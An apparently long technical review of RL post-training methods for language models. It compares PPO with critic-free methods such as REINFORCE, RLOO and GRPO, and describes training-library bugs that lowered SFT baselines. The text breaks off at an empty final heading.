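On dialogue with Llama, REINFORCE beat PPO by 23.3 points. Vanilla policy gradient, which also has a critic, beat PPO by 20.3, so only the remaining 3.0 points can come from removing the critic. The same subtraction works for the other two tasks and extends to RLOO.

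| Step | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO to vanilla policy gradient: λ = 1, no clipping or ratio | +2.8 | +7.2 | +20.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient to REINFORCE: no critic | +0.3 | +1.5 | +3.0 |
| REINFORCE to RLOO: 4 responses per prompt instead of 1 | +7.2 | +5.8 | +8.8 |
| Total lead of RLOO over PPO | +10.3 | +14.5 | +32.1 |

Removing the critic gave the smallest gain of any step on every task. It could have had no effect, since a win rate near 50% on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and results could also vary between training runs. On dialogue with Pythia, RLOO did 3.9 points better with two responses per prompt than with four, a larger difference than any of the three gains from removing the critic.

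The table shows where the gap arose but not which setting caused it. Clipping is an unlikely cause because turning it off hardly changed the reward. The remaining candidate is λ, but Ahmadian and colleagues do not report the value they used for PPO in the main comparison. A value of 0 or 0.5 would easily explain the low scores. In a 40-token response with λ at 0.5, the final reward has almost no direct effect on the advantages of the first 25 tokens, which depend almost entirely on the critic. If λ was 0.95, however, raising it to 1 seems too small a change to add 20 points, unless the critic was very inaccurate or the PPO code had some other fault.

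Vanilla policy gradient did share one weakness with PPO: high perplexity on the dataset's preferred answers (lower is better). In Ahmadian and colleagues' tests of the Llama dialogue models, PPO scored 40.4 and vanilla policy gradient 39.0, while REINFORCE and RLOO scored between 27 and 30. Training with a critic may therefore have done some damage that the win rates barely reflect.

### Sixteen-token answers

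Response lengths also suggest that something went wrong with PPO. On dialogue with Llama, PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for vanilla policy gradient, 47.2 for REINFORCE, about 60 for RLOO, and up to 62.4 for RAFT, which repeatedly fine-tunes the model on the best of several responses. When a user asked why it hurts to stretch too hard, the PPO model answered, "Stretching too hard can cause muscle soreness or injury." The RLOO models also explained why and advised the user to stretch gradually.

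The PPO model's answer is correct, but GPT-4 was asked which response was more helpful, and one short sentence will usually lose to a fuller explanation. PPO's 32.0% may therefore be largely due to the model having learned to stop too early.

A low λ combined with a poor critic could produce this behaviour. Suppose there is no KL penalty and the critic predicts a reward of 1 at every point, while finished responses earn 3. At λ = 0, an ordinary token has an advantage of 0, because the prediction is the same before and after it. The end marker has an advantage of 2, so training makes the model more likely to stop. At λ = 1, every token has an advantage of 2, so stopping has no special benefit. The effect would fade as the critic improved, but by then the model might already have become terse. Ahmadian and colleagues did not test this explanation, but answers a third as long as those of the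 other methods were a good reason to check the critic and λ before comparing win rates.

The low score looks even stranger when compared with other studies. DPO beat PPO by 29.9 points on dialogue with Llama, but Xu and colleagues, using another Llama model and the same dataset, found that PPO beat DPO even with small batches and no advantage normalization.

### Learning rates and samples

Ahmadian and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each method, trying 0.000001, 0.00001 and 0.00002 for RLOO and RAFT but only the first two values for PPO and vanilla policy gradient. The extra trial did not help RLOO, because every method ended up with 0.000001. This was the lowest rate they tried, though, so a lower one might have suited some methods better. They list no search over λ or the critic's settings in the main comparison. PPO and vanilla policy gradient got the same two trials, so the number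 of learning rates tried can't explain the 20.3-point difference between them.

The number of responses is a bigger difference. Ahmadian and colleagues trained the summarisation models for 600 steps with batches of 512, so PPO would have learned from about 307,000 responses. RLOO generates several responses to each prompt in the same number of steps, and with four per prompt it would have learned from about 1.2 million. They compared RLOO with RAFT at equal numbers of responses, but did not do the same for RLOO and PPO.

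The step from REINFORCE to RLOO therefore combines a better reward baseline with more data. It was the largest step on summarisation, accounting for 7.2 of the 10.3 points. PPO could also have sampled four responses per prompt, which would have isolated the reward baseline much better in the comparison with RLOO. RLOO's gain also shows that noise still mattered. This is consistent with the case against PPO, which is only that reducing noise is not worth adding bias, because RLOO reduces noise without adding bias.

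### What remains of the argument

Ahmadian and colleagues could accept all of this and still make a good case for simpler methods. In their tests, PPO did best with λ = 1, the value at which it relies least on the critic, and they found no benefit from clipping, its best-known feature. Tuning PPO well on their tasks would therefore mean turning most of it off. The critic would then serve only as a reward baseline, and a moving average worked about as well for that purpose with almost no computation. They could therefore take vanilla policy gradient's 52.3% as confirmation that PPO is needlessly complicated.

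That argument supports the claim that REINFORCE works as well as PPO with less compute, but not the stronger claim that PPO produces worse models. It also depends on the critic they used, since a better critic could change the best value of λ. Huang and colleagues got good summaries with λ at 0.95 and a critic initialized from the reward model's weights. They note that this initialization can greatly improve the first updates and reduce how far the model drifts during training.

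Ease of use is an advantage too. Even a capable research group evidently struggled to get good results from PPO with two learning rates. For a team that can do only a few runs, how well PPO works after those runs may matter more than how well it can work at its best.

RLOO clearly uses less memory than PPO, but how much time it saves depends on how time is measured. Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024), a post announcing an RLOO implementation, reports that RLOO needed 50–70% less memory than PPO and ran two to three times as fast. *REBEL* (2024), a paper on a rival method, measured time and memory for batches of 512 prompts. It describes PPO as slow because it updates two networks, and RLOO with four responses per prompt as slow because it has to generate four times as many responses.

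### A stronger PPO on the same summaries

*REBEL* also puts results from several papers side by side for Pythia-6.9B on the Reddit summaries. The PPO model of Huang and colleagues won 77.6% of its comparisons with human-written summaries, 10.0 points more than the PPO model of Ahmadian and colleagues and 0.3 points less than their best RLOO model. If the two PPO scores are comparable, nearly all of RLOO's lead over PPO on this task disappears.

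The two groups' results are only roughly comparable, because each group trained its own SFT and reward models, and Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 to judge their main results. They also trained PPO on a million responses, about three times as many as the other group used.

RLOO results from the same two setups give some idea of how much the other differences mattered. Hugging Face started from the SFT and reward models of Huang and colleagues and trained RLOO with two responses per prompt. Its RLOO model won 78.7% of comparisons, against 74.2% for Ahmadian and colleagues' model. RLOO gained 4.5 points between the setups, while PPO gained 10.0. The 5.5-point difference is a rough estimate of how much the original setup disadvantaged PPO in particular, and it is larger than REINFORCE's original 3.1-point lead over PPO on this task.

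Hugging Face built its RLOO program on a new PPO program, which followed the one by Huang and colleagues. RLOO and PPO therefore shared most of their code as well as their starting models. RLOO performed about as well as PPO, with GPT-4 as the judge.

In that comparison, a known numerical fault affected RLOO more than PPO. The programs stored numbers in a 16-bit format, and rounding gave the same model slightly different probabilities during generation and training. In the post's example, PPO's ratio for a single token was typically off by about 5%. RLOO used one ratio for the whole response, so the errors accumulated. Over 53 tokens, independent errors of 5% add up to about 37%, well outside the 20% that clipping allows. Clipping removed the gradient from about 3% of PPO's data and 20–40% of RLOO's. With a single update per batch, RLOO should in theory have lost none. RLOO still matched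 PPO, so the result may understate how well RLOO can do.

*MA-RLHF* (2024) reports another tie, between PPO and RLOO with four responses per prompt, again on Reddit summaries but with the smaller Gemma-2B model. Both methods started from the same policy and reward model and used the same settings except for the policy's learning rate. The paper's own method, a version of PPO that treats groups of tokens as single actions, did better than both. This is some evidence against the view that treating the whole response as one action is always enough, although the authors had more reason to tune their own method than the other two.

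### A benchmark in which PPO still lost

A much larger comparison again put PPO well behind, so the ties do not settle the question. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) aimed to extend the work of Ahmadian and colleagues, whose search over settings they considered somewhat limited. They gave each algorithm a fixed compute budget, trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models on the same two tasks, and tried three values for each of three settings. The figures below are win rates against the SFT model, according to the larger of two judges.

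| Method | Reddit summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| Actor-critic | 56% | 59% |
| REINFORCE | 64% | 67% |
| REINFORCE with a reward baseline | 69% | 69% |
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO, trained on fresh samples | 69% | 69% |

PPO trailed REINFORCE with a reward baseline by 10 or 11 points. With 200 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The judge was right only about 70% of the time, but random mistakes would pull both win rates towards 50% and shrink the measured gap.

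Actor-critic, an older method in which a critic also guides the policy, did no better than PPO, so the critic could be the problem. But Spangher and colleagues say the reward baseline in their best version of REINFORCE is typically the expected value of the current state. Programmers usually estimate that value with a learned network, which is a critic. If Spangher and colleagues did this, one of the strongest methods in the table also had a critic.

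Spangher and colleagues tuned the learning rate, the strength of the KL penalty and the sampling temperature for both PPO and REINFORCE. Both algorithms had the same number of trials, and the search covered most of what an experimenter can choose for REINFORCE, which has no λ. For PPO, it left out λ, the setting that had mattered most in the test by Ahmadian and colleagues. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that concentrating on one algorithm might give better results than their broad survey. Their result is good evidence that PPO does poorly under a modest standard search, but weaker evidence about how well it can perform.

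### REINFORCE++

Later work on methods without a critic has brought back several parts of PPO. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps PPO's clipped objective and its KL penalty within the reward. It also normalizes advantages over the whole batch, which was one of the changes that helped PPO in Xu and colleagues' programming experiments. Hu, Liu and colleagues describe one variant, which also subtracts the average reward for each prompt, as equivalent to PPO with λ at 1 and no critic.

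The basic version samples only one response per prompt and uses the batch's average reward as its baseline. This takes little compute, but the baseline ignores how difficult each prompt is. Suppose every response to an easy prompt earns 5 and every response to a hard one earns 1. In a batch with one of each, the average is 3, so training makes the sampled response to the easy prompt more likely even though it is no better than the alternatives. A good critic would avoid this by predicting 5 for the easy prompt, and RLOO would avoid it by comparing several responses to the same prompt.

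This weakness did not show on chat. Hu and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts and tested it on Arena-Hard. REINFORCE++ scored 46.7, and GRPO and RLOO, with four responses per prompt, scored 46.8 and 44.6. ReMax, which compares each response with the model's most likely response, scored 45.1. Although GRPO and REINFORCE++ scored almost the same, GRPO's KL divergence from the starting model rose much faster.

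In this experiment, sampling four responses per prompt brought no clear benefit, though it had added 6 to 9 points for Ahmadian and colleagues. The difference may be partly due to how each group counted a batch. Hu and colleagues describe batches with a fixed number of responses, so sampling four per prompt means using a quarter as many prompts, and the amount of data per update stays the same.

The chat comparison did not include PPO, so it can help someone choose among methods without a critic but can't show whether dropping the critic helped. Hu and colleagues did, however, run PPO on mathematics problems that a model solves with Python. PPO scored 21.9% on average, and their variant with a per-prompt mean scored 24.1%. They do not report PPO's λ, which could matter far more on these problems than on short summaries, because at λ = 0.95 the final reward of a 1,000-token solution has practically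 no direct effect on the first token.

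## Why did PPO fail on long reasoning, and what did repairing it show?

By early 2025, researchers were training models to work through a mathematics problem over thousands of tokens, trying ideas and checking them before answering. The best-known project, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), used GRPO. PPO with its usual RLHF settings made such models worse. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, traced the failure to two faults in the way people trained the critic. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer.)

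Yuan and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, mostly on contest problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. Their main test was AIME, an American high-school contest with 30 problems a year. Soon after training began, responses became much shorter and accuracy fell. The reward depended only on the final answer, so it could not have favored short responses directly. They therefore examined the advantage PPO assigned to each token.

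### A critic that undervalues unfinished work

PPO users often start the critic as a copy of the reward model, as Huang and colleagues did for summarization. But the reward model was trained to score finished responses, so it tends to give a partial solution a low score for being incomplete, even when the solution is likely to end up correct.

A copied critic's prediction rises as the response becomes more complete, even if the chance of a correct answer stays the same. GAE counts each rise towards the tokens' advantages. Yuan and colleagues found that the earlier a token came, the more its advantage was overestimated. They concluded that this bias pushed the model towards short responses.

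This could happen, for example, if the critic predicts −0.6 for unfinished working and 0.2 for text that has started to give an answer. Suppose the model breaks off its working, finishes a wrong answer 30 tokens later and receives a reward of −1. The rise in the prediction adds 0.8 to the advantage of the token that broke off the working. The fall from 0.2 to −1 at the end should outweigh that, but with λ at 0.95, only 21% of it counts towards a token 30 tokens earlier. The token's advantage is therefore about +0.5, and PPO makes the model more likely to rush to an answer. With λ at 1, the advantage would have been −0.4.

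### How the final reward fades

The second fault would exist even without the copied critic. Suppose a correct solution earns a reward of 1 and a new critic predicts 0 at every token. The only prediction error is then at the last token, and GAE multiplies it by λ for each token it moves back. The table shows the share of the reward that reaches an earlier token.

| Tokens before the end | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.999 | λ = 1 |
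|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% | 100% |
| 1,000 | about 5 in 10²³ | 0.004% | 37% | 100% |

The usual value of 0.95 came from simulated robots and games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode.

An accurate critic could make up for the loss, because its prediction would rise as soon as the model found the key step, and that step would get credit at once. But the critic normally learns from targets calculated with the same λ. In the example, its target 100 tokens before the end is 0.006, so it learns to predict a value near zero for the early part of a correct solution. The reward changes the predictions for earlier tokens only gradually, over many updates, while the policy keeps changing. As a result, the critic is least reliable for the early tokens, where the policy depends on it most.

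### Two repairs

Yuan and colleagues first pretrained the critic. They held the policy fixed, had it generate responses, and trained the critic to predict the rewards those responses earned. They started training the policy only once the critic's error was low.

They also used separate values of λ for the critic and the policy. The critic's targets used λ = 1, so the target at every token was the reward the response received. The policy kept a lower λ to make its updates less noisy. They called the result value-calibrated PPO, or VC-PPO.

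They reported that the two repairs raised PPO's AIME score from 5.6 to 49.0, but the unrepaired model could use 8,000 tokens of context and the repaired one 16,000. With 8,000 tokens for both, the score rose from 5.6 to 41.9, so the repairs account for about 36 of the 43 points. The table shows the 8,000-token runs.

| Method | λ for the critic | λ for the policy | AIME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6 |
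| GRPO | – | – | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 1 | 29.4 |

The score also varied with the length of pretraining, and in an early comparison it was 20.6 after 50 steps, 30.1 after 100 and 25.1 after 150. Yuan and colleagues also list a run without separate λ values, but its AIME score is 29.4, the same as the run with λ at 1 for both. The two are probably the same run, in which case the result doesn't show how a pretrained critic would do with λ at 0.95 for both.

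VC-PPO beat GRPO by 6.1 points with the shorter context and by 9.9 with the longer one, 48.8 to 38.9. On science questions and competitive programming, the two were within a point. Yuan and colleagues tried four policy λs and three lengths of pretraining for VC-PPO, but they report no search over GRPO's settings. VC-PPO also beat GRPO at the usual λ of 0.95, so its lead does not come only from picking the best of four values, though it would have lost at two of them.

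Their GRPO also seems to have had room to improve. DeepSeek's own GRPO run on a Qwen model of the same size scored 47.0, 8.1 points higher. DeepSeek did not publish its training data, so better data may explain some of the difference. Still, VC-PPO beat DeepSeek's score by only 1.8 points, about half an AIME problem.

### A simpler repair

Ahmadian and colleagues had already found that PPO did best on dialogue with λ at 1. On long reasoning, this setting removes the fading. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used it for both critic and policy, and avoided the other fault by starting the critic from the base language model instead of a reward model. Training was stable and needed no separate pretraining for the critic, whereas with λ at 0.95 the reward rose slowly and response lengths became unstable.

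Hu, Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with PPO that scored 48.1% on AIME 2024. They did not run GRPO themselves, but compared their result with the 47.0% that DeepSeek had published for it. DeepSeek developed GRPO, so a careless implementation is unlikely to have lowered its score. However, the two models were trained on different data, and Hu, Zhang and colleagues added a final stage of training on about 13,000 especially hard problems. Their lead, equal to a third of one AIME problem, is good evidence that PPO can keep up with GRPO, but not that it is better.

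GRPO's developers reached much the same conclusion. An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* compares the two methods on MATH, a set of contest problems, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95, but changing λ to 1 removed most of the gap. The developers still preferred GRPO because PPO needs this tuning and a second large network. They also doubt that any critic can predict rewards well during long reasoning, since the model may later revise or contradict what it has written.

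PPO with λ at 1 did even better in a project called Logic-RL, where it clearly beat both GRPO and REINFORCE++, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results. But a λ of 1 does not suit every task. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training on sets of only four problems was unstable with λ at 1 and stable with a lower λ. VC-PPO also did much worse with a policy λ of 1 than with 0.99. Batch size may explain part of the disagreement, because Hu, Zhang and colleagues averaged over 8,192 responses per update, which removes much of the noise that a λ of 1 adds.

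PPO still fails in some recent comparisons. *SPPO* (April 2026) reported that standard PPO struggled to improve consistently on its starting model. This result is evidence against critics in general only if PPO had a suitable λ and a well-trained critic. *SPPO*'s own method also uses a critic, which predicts only how likely the model is to solve each problem. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this method only slightly outscored GRPO, 48.06 to 47.08.

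### A well-tuned critic that cannot rank steps

None of these repairs guarantees that the critic can serve its original purpose, which is to identify the parts of a response that earned the reward. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) tested whether it could in *VinePPO*, after tuning PPO unusually thoroughly. They searched over λ, the KL coefficient, the batch size, the sampling temperature, the number of responses per prompt and the number of passes over each batch. They also adopted implementation details from Huang and colleagues and from Ivison and colleagues. The best λ was again 1. They ran the search on a model with 1.1 billion parameters and used the same settings for one with 7 billion.

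Kazemnejad and colleagues gave the critic five possible next steps from the same point in a solution. For most of training, it picked the best one about as often as chance would, or one time in five, even though it scored well by the usual measure. Its explained variance, the share of the variation in outcomes that its predictions account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9. The researchers also estimated the true value of many partial solutions by having the model finish each one 256 times and counting the correct answers.

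A critic can do well on the first test and badly on the second because much of the variation in the chance of success is between problems. Suppose this chance has a standard deviation of 0.35 between problems and 0.15 between partial solutions to the same problem. A critic that predicted only the average chance of success for each problem would explain 84% of the variance, but its predictions would not distinguish good steps from bad ones.

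VinePPO replaces the critic with sampling. At each step of a solution, the model writes nine continuations, and the share that reach the right answer becomes the value of that point. The advantage of a step is the change in this value. VinePPO scored higher than PPO, GRPO, RLOO and a variant of DPO with both models, on MATH and on a set of easier school problems. Its lead over PPO was wider on MATH, where PPO's accuracy with the larger model was 42.8%. A training step with the larger model took 583 seconds, compared with 312 for PPO, but VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time PPO took.

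VinePPO used the settings that Kazemnejad and colleagues had chosen for PPO, so any unevenness in tuning favoured PPO. Its win is therefore good evidence that the critic is a real weakness of PPO and not just a component that was tuned too little. With λ at 1, a critic that ranks steps badly does not bias the policy updates, but it does little to identify the step that mattered. Solutions in these experiments were capped at 1,024 tokens, so the weakness is not limited to very long reasoning.

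The results for the other methods are less reliable. GRPO and RLOO also started from PPO's settings, but Kazemnejad and colleagues retuned only the KL coefficient, trying five values, and kept the learning rate and the eight responses per prompt. All methods trained on the same number of responses, but that count excluded VinePPO's extra continuations, and the same amount of computation could have gone to larger groups for GRPO. For the DPO variant, the researchers searched over β, the number of pairs and the length of training. This variant adds a penalty when a correct response becomes less likely, which guards against the failure that Razin and colleagues found in ordinary DPO.

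### VAPO's ten-point lead

A month after publishing VC-PPO, the ByteDance group reported a much higher score in *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). They made seven changes to PPO and reached 60 on AIME 2024, compared with 47 for DeepSeek's GRPO model and 50 for DAPO, an improved version of GRPO. The group then removed each change in turn.

| Change removed | Score without it | Concerns the critic's predictions or their use | Also used in DAPO |
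|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the critic | 11 | yes | no |
| Separate λ for critic and policy | 33 | yes | no |
| λ adjusted to response length | 45 | yes | no |
| Higher upper limit for clipping | 46 | no | yes |
| Averaging the loss over tokens, not responses | 53 | no | yes |
| Extra imitation of correct solutions | 54 | no | no |
| Several responses per prompt | 55 | no | yes |

VAPO scored 11 without critic pretraining, which confirms that a badly initialised critic alone can cause the collapse. The seven losses add up to 123 points, but the changes together raised PPO's score by only 55. The changes depend on one another, so the table can't show how much of VAPO's gain came from each.

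For a response of $l$ tokens, VAPO sets the policy's λ to

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,l}$$

That gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000, so the final reward reaches further back in a longer response. But only about two billionths of it reaches the first token, whatever the length. VAPO therefore still relies on the critic for most of a long response, unlike *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. This would explain why pretraining the critic mattered so much.

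Yue and colleagues took the scores for GRPO and DAPO from earlier reports without rerunning either method. DAPO is a stronger baseline than plain GRPO, and several of VAPO's developers had also worked on it, so it had probably been tuned carefully. But VAPO also learns by imitating correct solutions, which does not require a critic, so DAPO could have done the same. Without this imitation, VAPO's lead over DAPO shrinks from 10 points to 4, and it is unknown whether adding it to DAPO would also have gained 6 points.

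### A stronger GRPO in 2026

*S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) gave critic-free methods a fairer test. It compared its actor-critic method, also called S3AC, with GRPO-X, a critic-free baseline that had most of the same refinements, including the same policy loss and the same filter for uninformative groups of responses. On the two largest models, GRPO-X also had a method for controlling how varied its responses were, which S3AC lacked. Both methods started from the same models and trained on the same prompts. The scores are averages over several benchmarks.

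| Model | GRPO-X | S3AC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion parameters | 42.7 | 43.3 |
| R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | 29.5 | 31.4 |
| Intern-S2-Preview, 35 billion | 76.4 | 80.5 |
| Intern-S2, 397 billion | 85.1 | 87.3 |

Part of S3AC's 4.1-point lead at 35 billion parameters came from choosing better prompts. S3AC used the critic's predictions and past results to pick prompts of medium difficulty, while GRPO-X did not. When S3AC picked prompts at random, it scored 79.0 and its lead fell to 2.6 points. GRPO-X could have selected prompts in a similar way using past results alone. At 397 billion parameters, both methods picked prompts at random, so prompt selection can't explain the lead at that size.

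At 35 billion parameters, Shen and colleagues also gave the critic more data by pretraining it on solutions that stronger policies had produced in earlier experiments. When they instead used a smaller set of solutions from the starting model alone, the score was 79.9, compared with 80.8 with the larger set at the same point in training, so the extra data probably added less than a point.

The tuning was more even than in the earlier studies but still not equal. Shen and colleagues tried four ways of initialising the critic's output layer and three limits on the size of its gradients, judging them by the critic's prediction error. They report no comparable search for GRPO-X's learning rate or group size. They compared the methods after similar numbers of updates, although each S3AC update took 27–40% longer. They also did not systematically repeat training with different seeds, so the 0.6-point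 lead on the smallest Qwen model means little.

The critic made a larger difference when the model wrote only one response per prompt. At 35 billion parameters, S3AC scored 80.9 and REINFORCE++ reached 70.4 before its performance collapsed. GRPO can't run with one response per prompt, and it can be unstable even with several. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) reports that GRPO often collapsed when training models that search for information, while PPO and REINFORCE trained steadily. PPO did better than GRPO on questions that needed one lookup but worse on those that needed several.

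### The winner can depend on batch size

Most of these comparisons used a single batch size. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) varied it across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They gave PPO the main repairs by using separate λ values for the policy and critic and making the policy's λ depend on response length. For mathematics, they also pretrained the critic. PPO generally did better than GRPO with small batches, and GRPO caught up as batches grew.

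They explain this by estimating how closely an update points in the ideal direction, where 1 is a perfect match:

$$\text{expected match} \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

Here $B$ is the number of responses per update, $\nu$ measures the noise, and $c$ is the match when $B is large enough that noise no longer matters. An inaccurate critic can lower $c$ but also reduces $\nu$. Suppose PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, and GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 400$. With 16 responses, PPO's match is 0.30 and GRPO's is 0.20. With 4,096 responses, PPO's is 0.79 and GRPO's is 0.95. The two are equal at about 433 responses.

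In their mathematics runs, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens, GRPO outperformed the PPO variant that relied most on its critic when each update used about 1,000 responses or more. It matched the variant that relied least on its critic from 256 responses. For agents on long tasks in a computer terminal, PPO kept its lead until the batch reached 2,048. VAPO, and S3AC at 35 billion parameters, used 512 responses per policy update. Their leads on long reasoning may therefore be real at that batch size but disappear with larger batches.

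This comparison was also unequal, because PPO's critic received information hidden from the policy. In mathematics, this included the correct answer and a worked solution, so PPO's lead with small batches might be smaller with an ordinary critic. The terminal runs used only one training seed. When Wei and colleagues included the estimated compute for training the critic, PPO was worthwhile mainly at small compute budgets. Once GRPO had caught up in accuracy, it needed less compute than PPO.

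## Can a faulty comparison baseline create an apparent advance?

When PPO collapsed on long reasoning, the models' answers became visibly worse, and researchers traced the collapse to how its critic had been trained. A bug in shared software can be much harder to notice, because training seems to go normally and only the score is lower. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech et al., 2026) found two bugs that had lowered the scores of ordinary SFT. Several groups had compared new methods with those scores and reported an advance.

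### Mixing imitation with reinforcement learning

Developers usually train a reasoning model first with SFT on a stronger model's worked solutions, then with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. SFT only teaches the model to copy, and the model learns little from reinforcement learning on a problem when every attempt fails. In 2025 several groups therefore proposed "mixed-policy" methods, which combine the two.

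*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called LUFFY. For each problem, the model writes seven solutions, and the program adds an eighth written by DeepSeek-R1. A solution's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of all eight. If the model's seven attempts all fail, the expert solution has an advantage of 7/8 and the model mostly imitates it. If six of the seven succeed, the expert solution's advantage is only 1/8, the same as each of the model's correct attempts.

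Other groups combined the stages differently. ReLIFT, the method in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (2025), collects the hardest problems during reinforcement learning and periodically pauses to fine-tune on worked solutions to them. *SRFT* (2025) applies both kinds of training to the same examples at once. Prefix-RFT has the model continue the opening of an expert solution, and HPT switches to imitation whenever all attempts at a problem fail.

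Yan and colleagues tested LUFFY on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model trained heavily on mathematics. LUFFY averaged 50.1 on six mathematics tests, compared with 45.5 for reinforcement learning alone, 44.1 for SFT alone and 48.2 for the two-stage method of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. It used 59% as much GPU time as the two-stage method. On three tests of science and general knowledge, LUFFY led the two-stage method by 13 points. Yan and colleagues concluded that SFT had made the model imitate its examples rigidly, which hurt its performance in other subjects.

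### Gradients that never reached the optimizer

A GPU often lacks the memory to process a whole batch of long solutions at once, so the program splits the batch into micro-batches, calculates a gradient for each, adds up the gradients and updates the model once. This is called gradient accumulation, and the result should be the same as if the whole batch had fit in memory.

The DeepSpeed library can save more GPU memory by keeping the optimizer's data in the computer's main memory, but the program then has to copy the gradients there from the GPU. In the faulty version, the copy instruction was in a branch that ran only for the first micro-batch. The GPU still added up the later gradients correctly, but they never reached the optimizer.

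If a program splits a batch of 64 solutions into eight micro-batches of eight, the optimizer learns from only eight of the 64. In three passes over the 46,000 solutions that Yan and colleagues used, about 17,000 of the 138,000 readings would affect the model. The smaller gradient probably did less harm than the lost data, because Adam-type optimizers largely adjust for gradient size.

The bug came from a September 2024 change to DeepSpeed, *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*, which was meant to stop the library from copying gradients at the wrong steps. Someone pointed out the bug in a comment on that change, but it remained for about a year and a half. Limozin wrote the repair, *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, which DeepSpeed's developers accepted in April 2026.

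DeepSpeed has since had similar faults. One, described in *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step*, made certain programs discard all gradients except the last. Another, in versions 0.18.6 to 0.18.10, left part of the gradient out of the average across GPUs. DeepSpeed's formula puts the error at about 22% of the gradient for a run with eight GPUs and four micro-batches. It is not known whether either fault affected a published comparison.

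### Short solutions that counted too much

The second bug was in OpenRLHF, a training library that can run on top of DeepSpeed. In SFT, every token of the example solutions should count equally towards the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts each token. OpenRLHF instead averaged the loss within each small batch and then averaged those averages.

Suppose one small batch contains 100 tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and another contains 900 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. The correct average is

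$$\frac{100 \times 2.0 + 900 \times 1.0}{1000} = 1.1$$

OpenRLHF's code would give $(2.0 + 1.0)/2 = 1.5$. This error affects training as well as the chart. The gradient comes from the same calculation, so each token in the short batch has nine times as much influence on the model as a token in the long one. The same thing happens when several GPUs each average their own share of the data.

According to Limozin and colleagues, the code came from pretraining programs, which pack text so that every batch has the same number of tokens. Averaging the batch averages gives the correct result in that case. In SFT, example solutions differ in length, so the fault affects almost every step. Programmers described the fault publicly in October 2024, but OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory, another popular library, still had it in April 2026.

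### Why the bugs favoured the new methods

Yan and colleagues ran SFT in OpenRLHF with DeepSpeed, where both bugs affected it. They ran their new method, LUFFY, in verl, which does not use DeepSpeed, so the optimizer bug lowered the SFT baseline's score but not LUFFY's. Prefix-RFT's developers took their SFT results from the LUFFY paper, so those results had the same fault. ReLIFT's developers ran SFT in Llama-Factory, which can also use the faulty DeepSpeed code, but they have not released their exact configuration.

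The loss bug was less one-sided. Early versions of verl also had it until it was fixed in November 2025, so it may have weakened some of the new methods too. Limozin and colleagues corrected it in LUFFY and ReLIFT before rerunning them.

### What the repairs were worth

To measure each bug's effect, Limozin and colleagues repeated the SFT stage on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with neither, one or both bugs fixed. They also ran SFT in verl as an independent check. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests and one test of general knowledge, with the standard deviation over three training runs.

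| SFT run | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 | 0.8 |
| Loss averaging repaired | 49.1 | 0.9 |
| Optimizer repaired | 53.4 | 0.4 |
| Both repaired | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| verl | 53.8 | 0.1 |

The optimizer repair alone added 5.1 points. The loss repair added 0.8 points on its own and 0.6 after the optimizer repair. With three runs each, gains that small could be partly chance, but the loss repair also made the loss steadier during training, which is less likely to be chance. The repaired OpenRLHF matched verl to within 0.2 points, so OpenRLHF probably had no other large bug that verl lacked.

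These bugs don't fully explain why the original SFT result was so low. The SFT scores published by Yan and colleagues average 44.4 on the same six tests, 3.9 points below even the faulty run in the table. Limozin and colleagues probably didn't evaluate more generously, because their own run of LUFFY scored lower than the published one. The original run may have split its batches into more pieces and so lost more data, but nobody has tested this.

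The table covers only the SFT stage. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2026), a study of hundreds of models, found that SFT scores can be a misleading guide to performance after reinforcement learning. Limozin and colleagues therefore had to run the reinforcement learning stage as well. The run that began from the repaired SFT model had a higher starting reward and a higher final score than the run that began from the faulty one.

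### The corrected ranking

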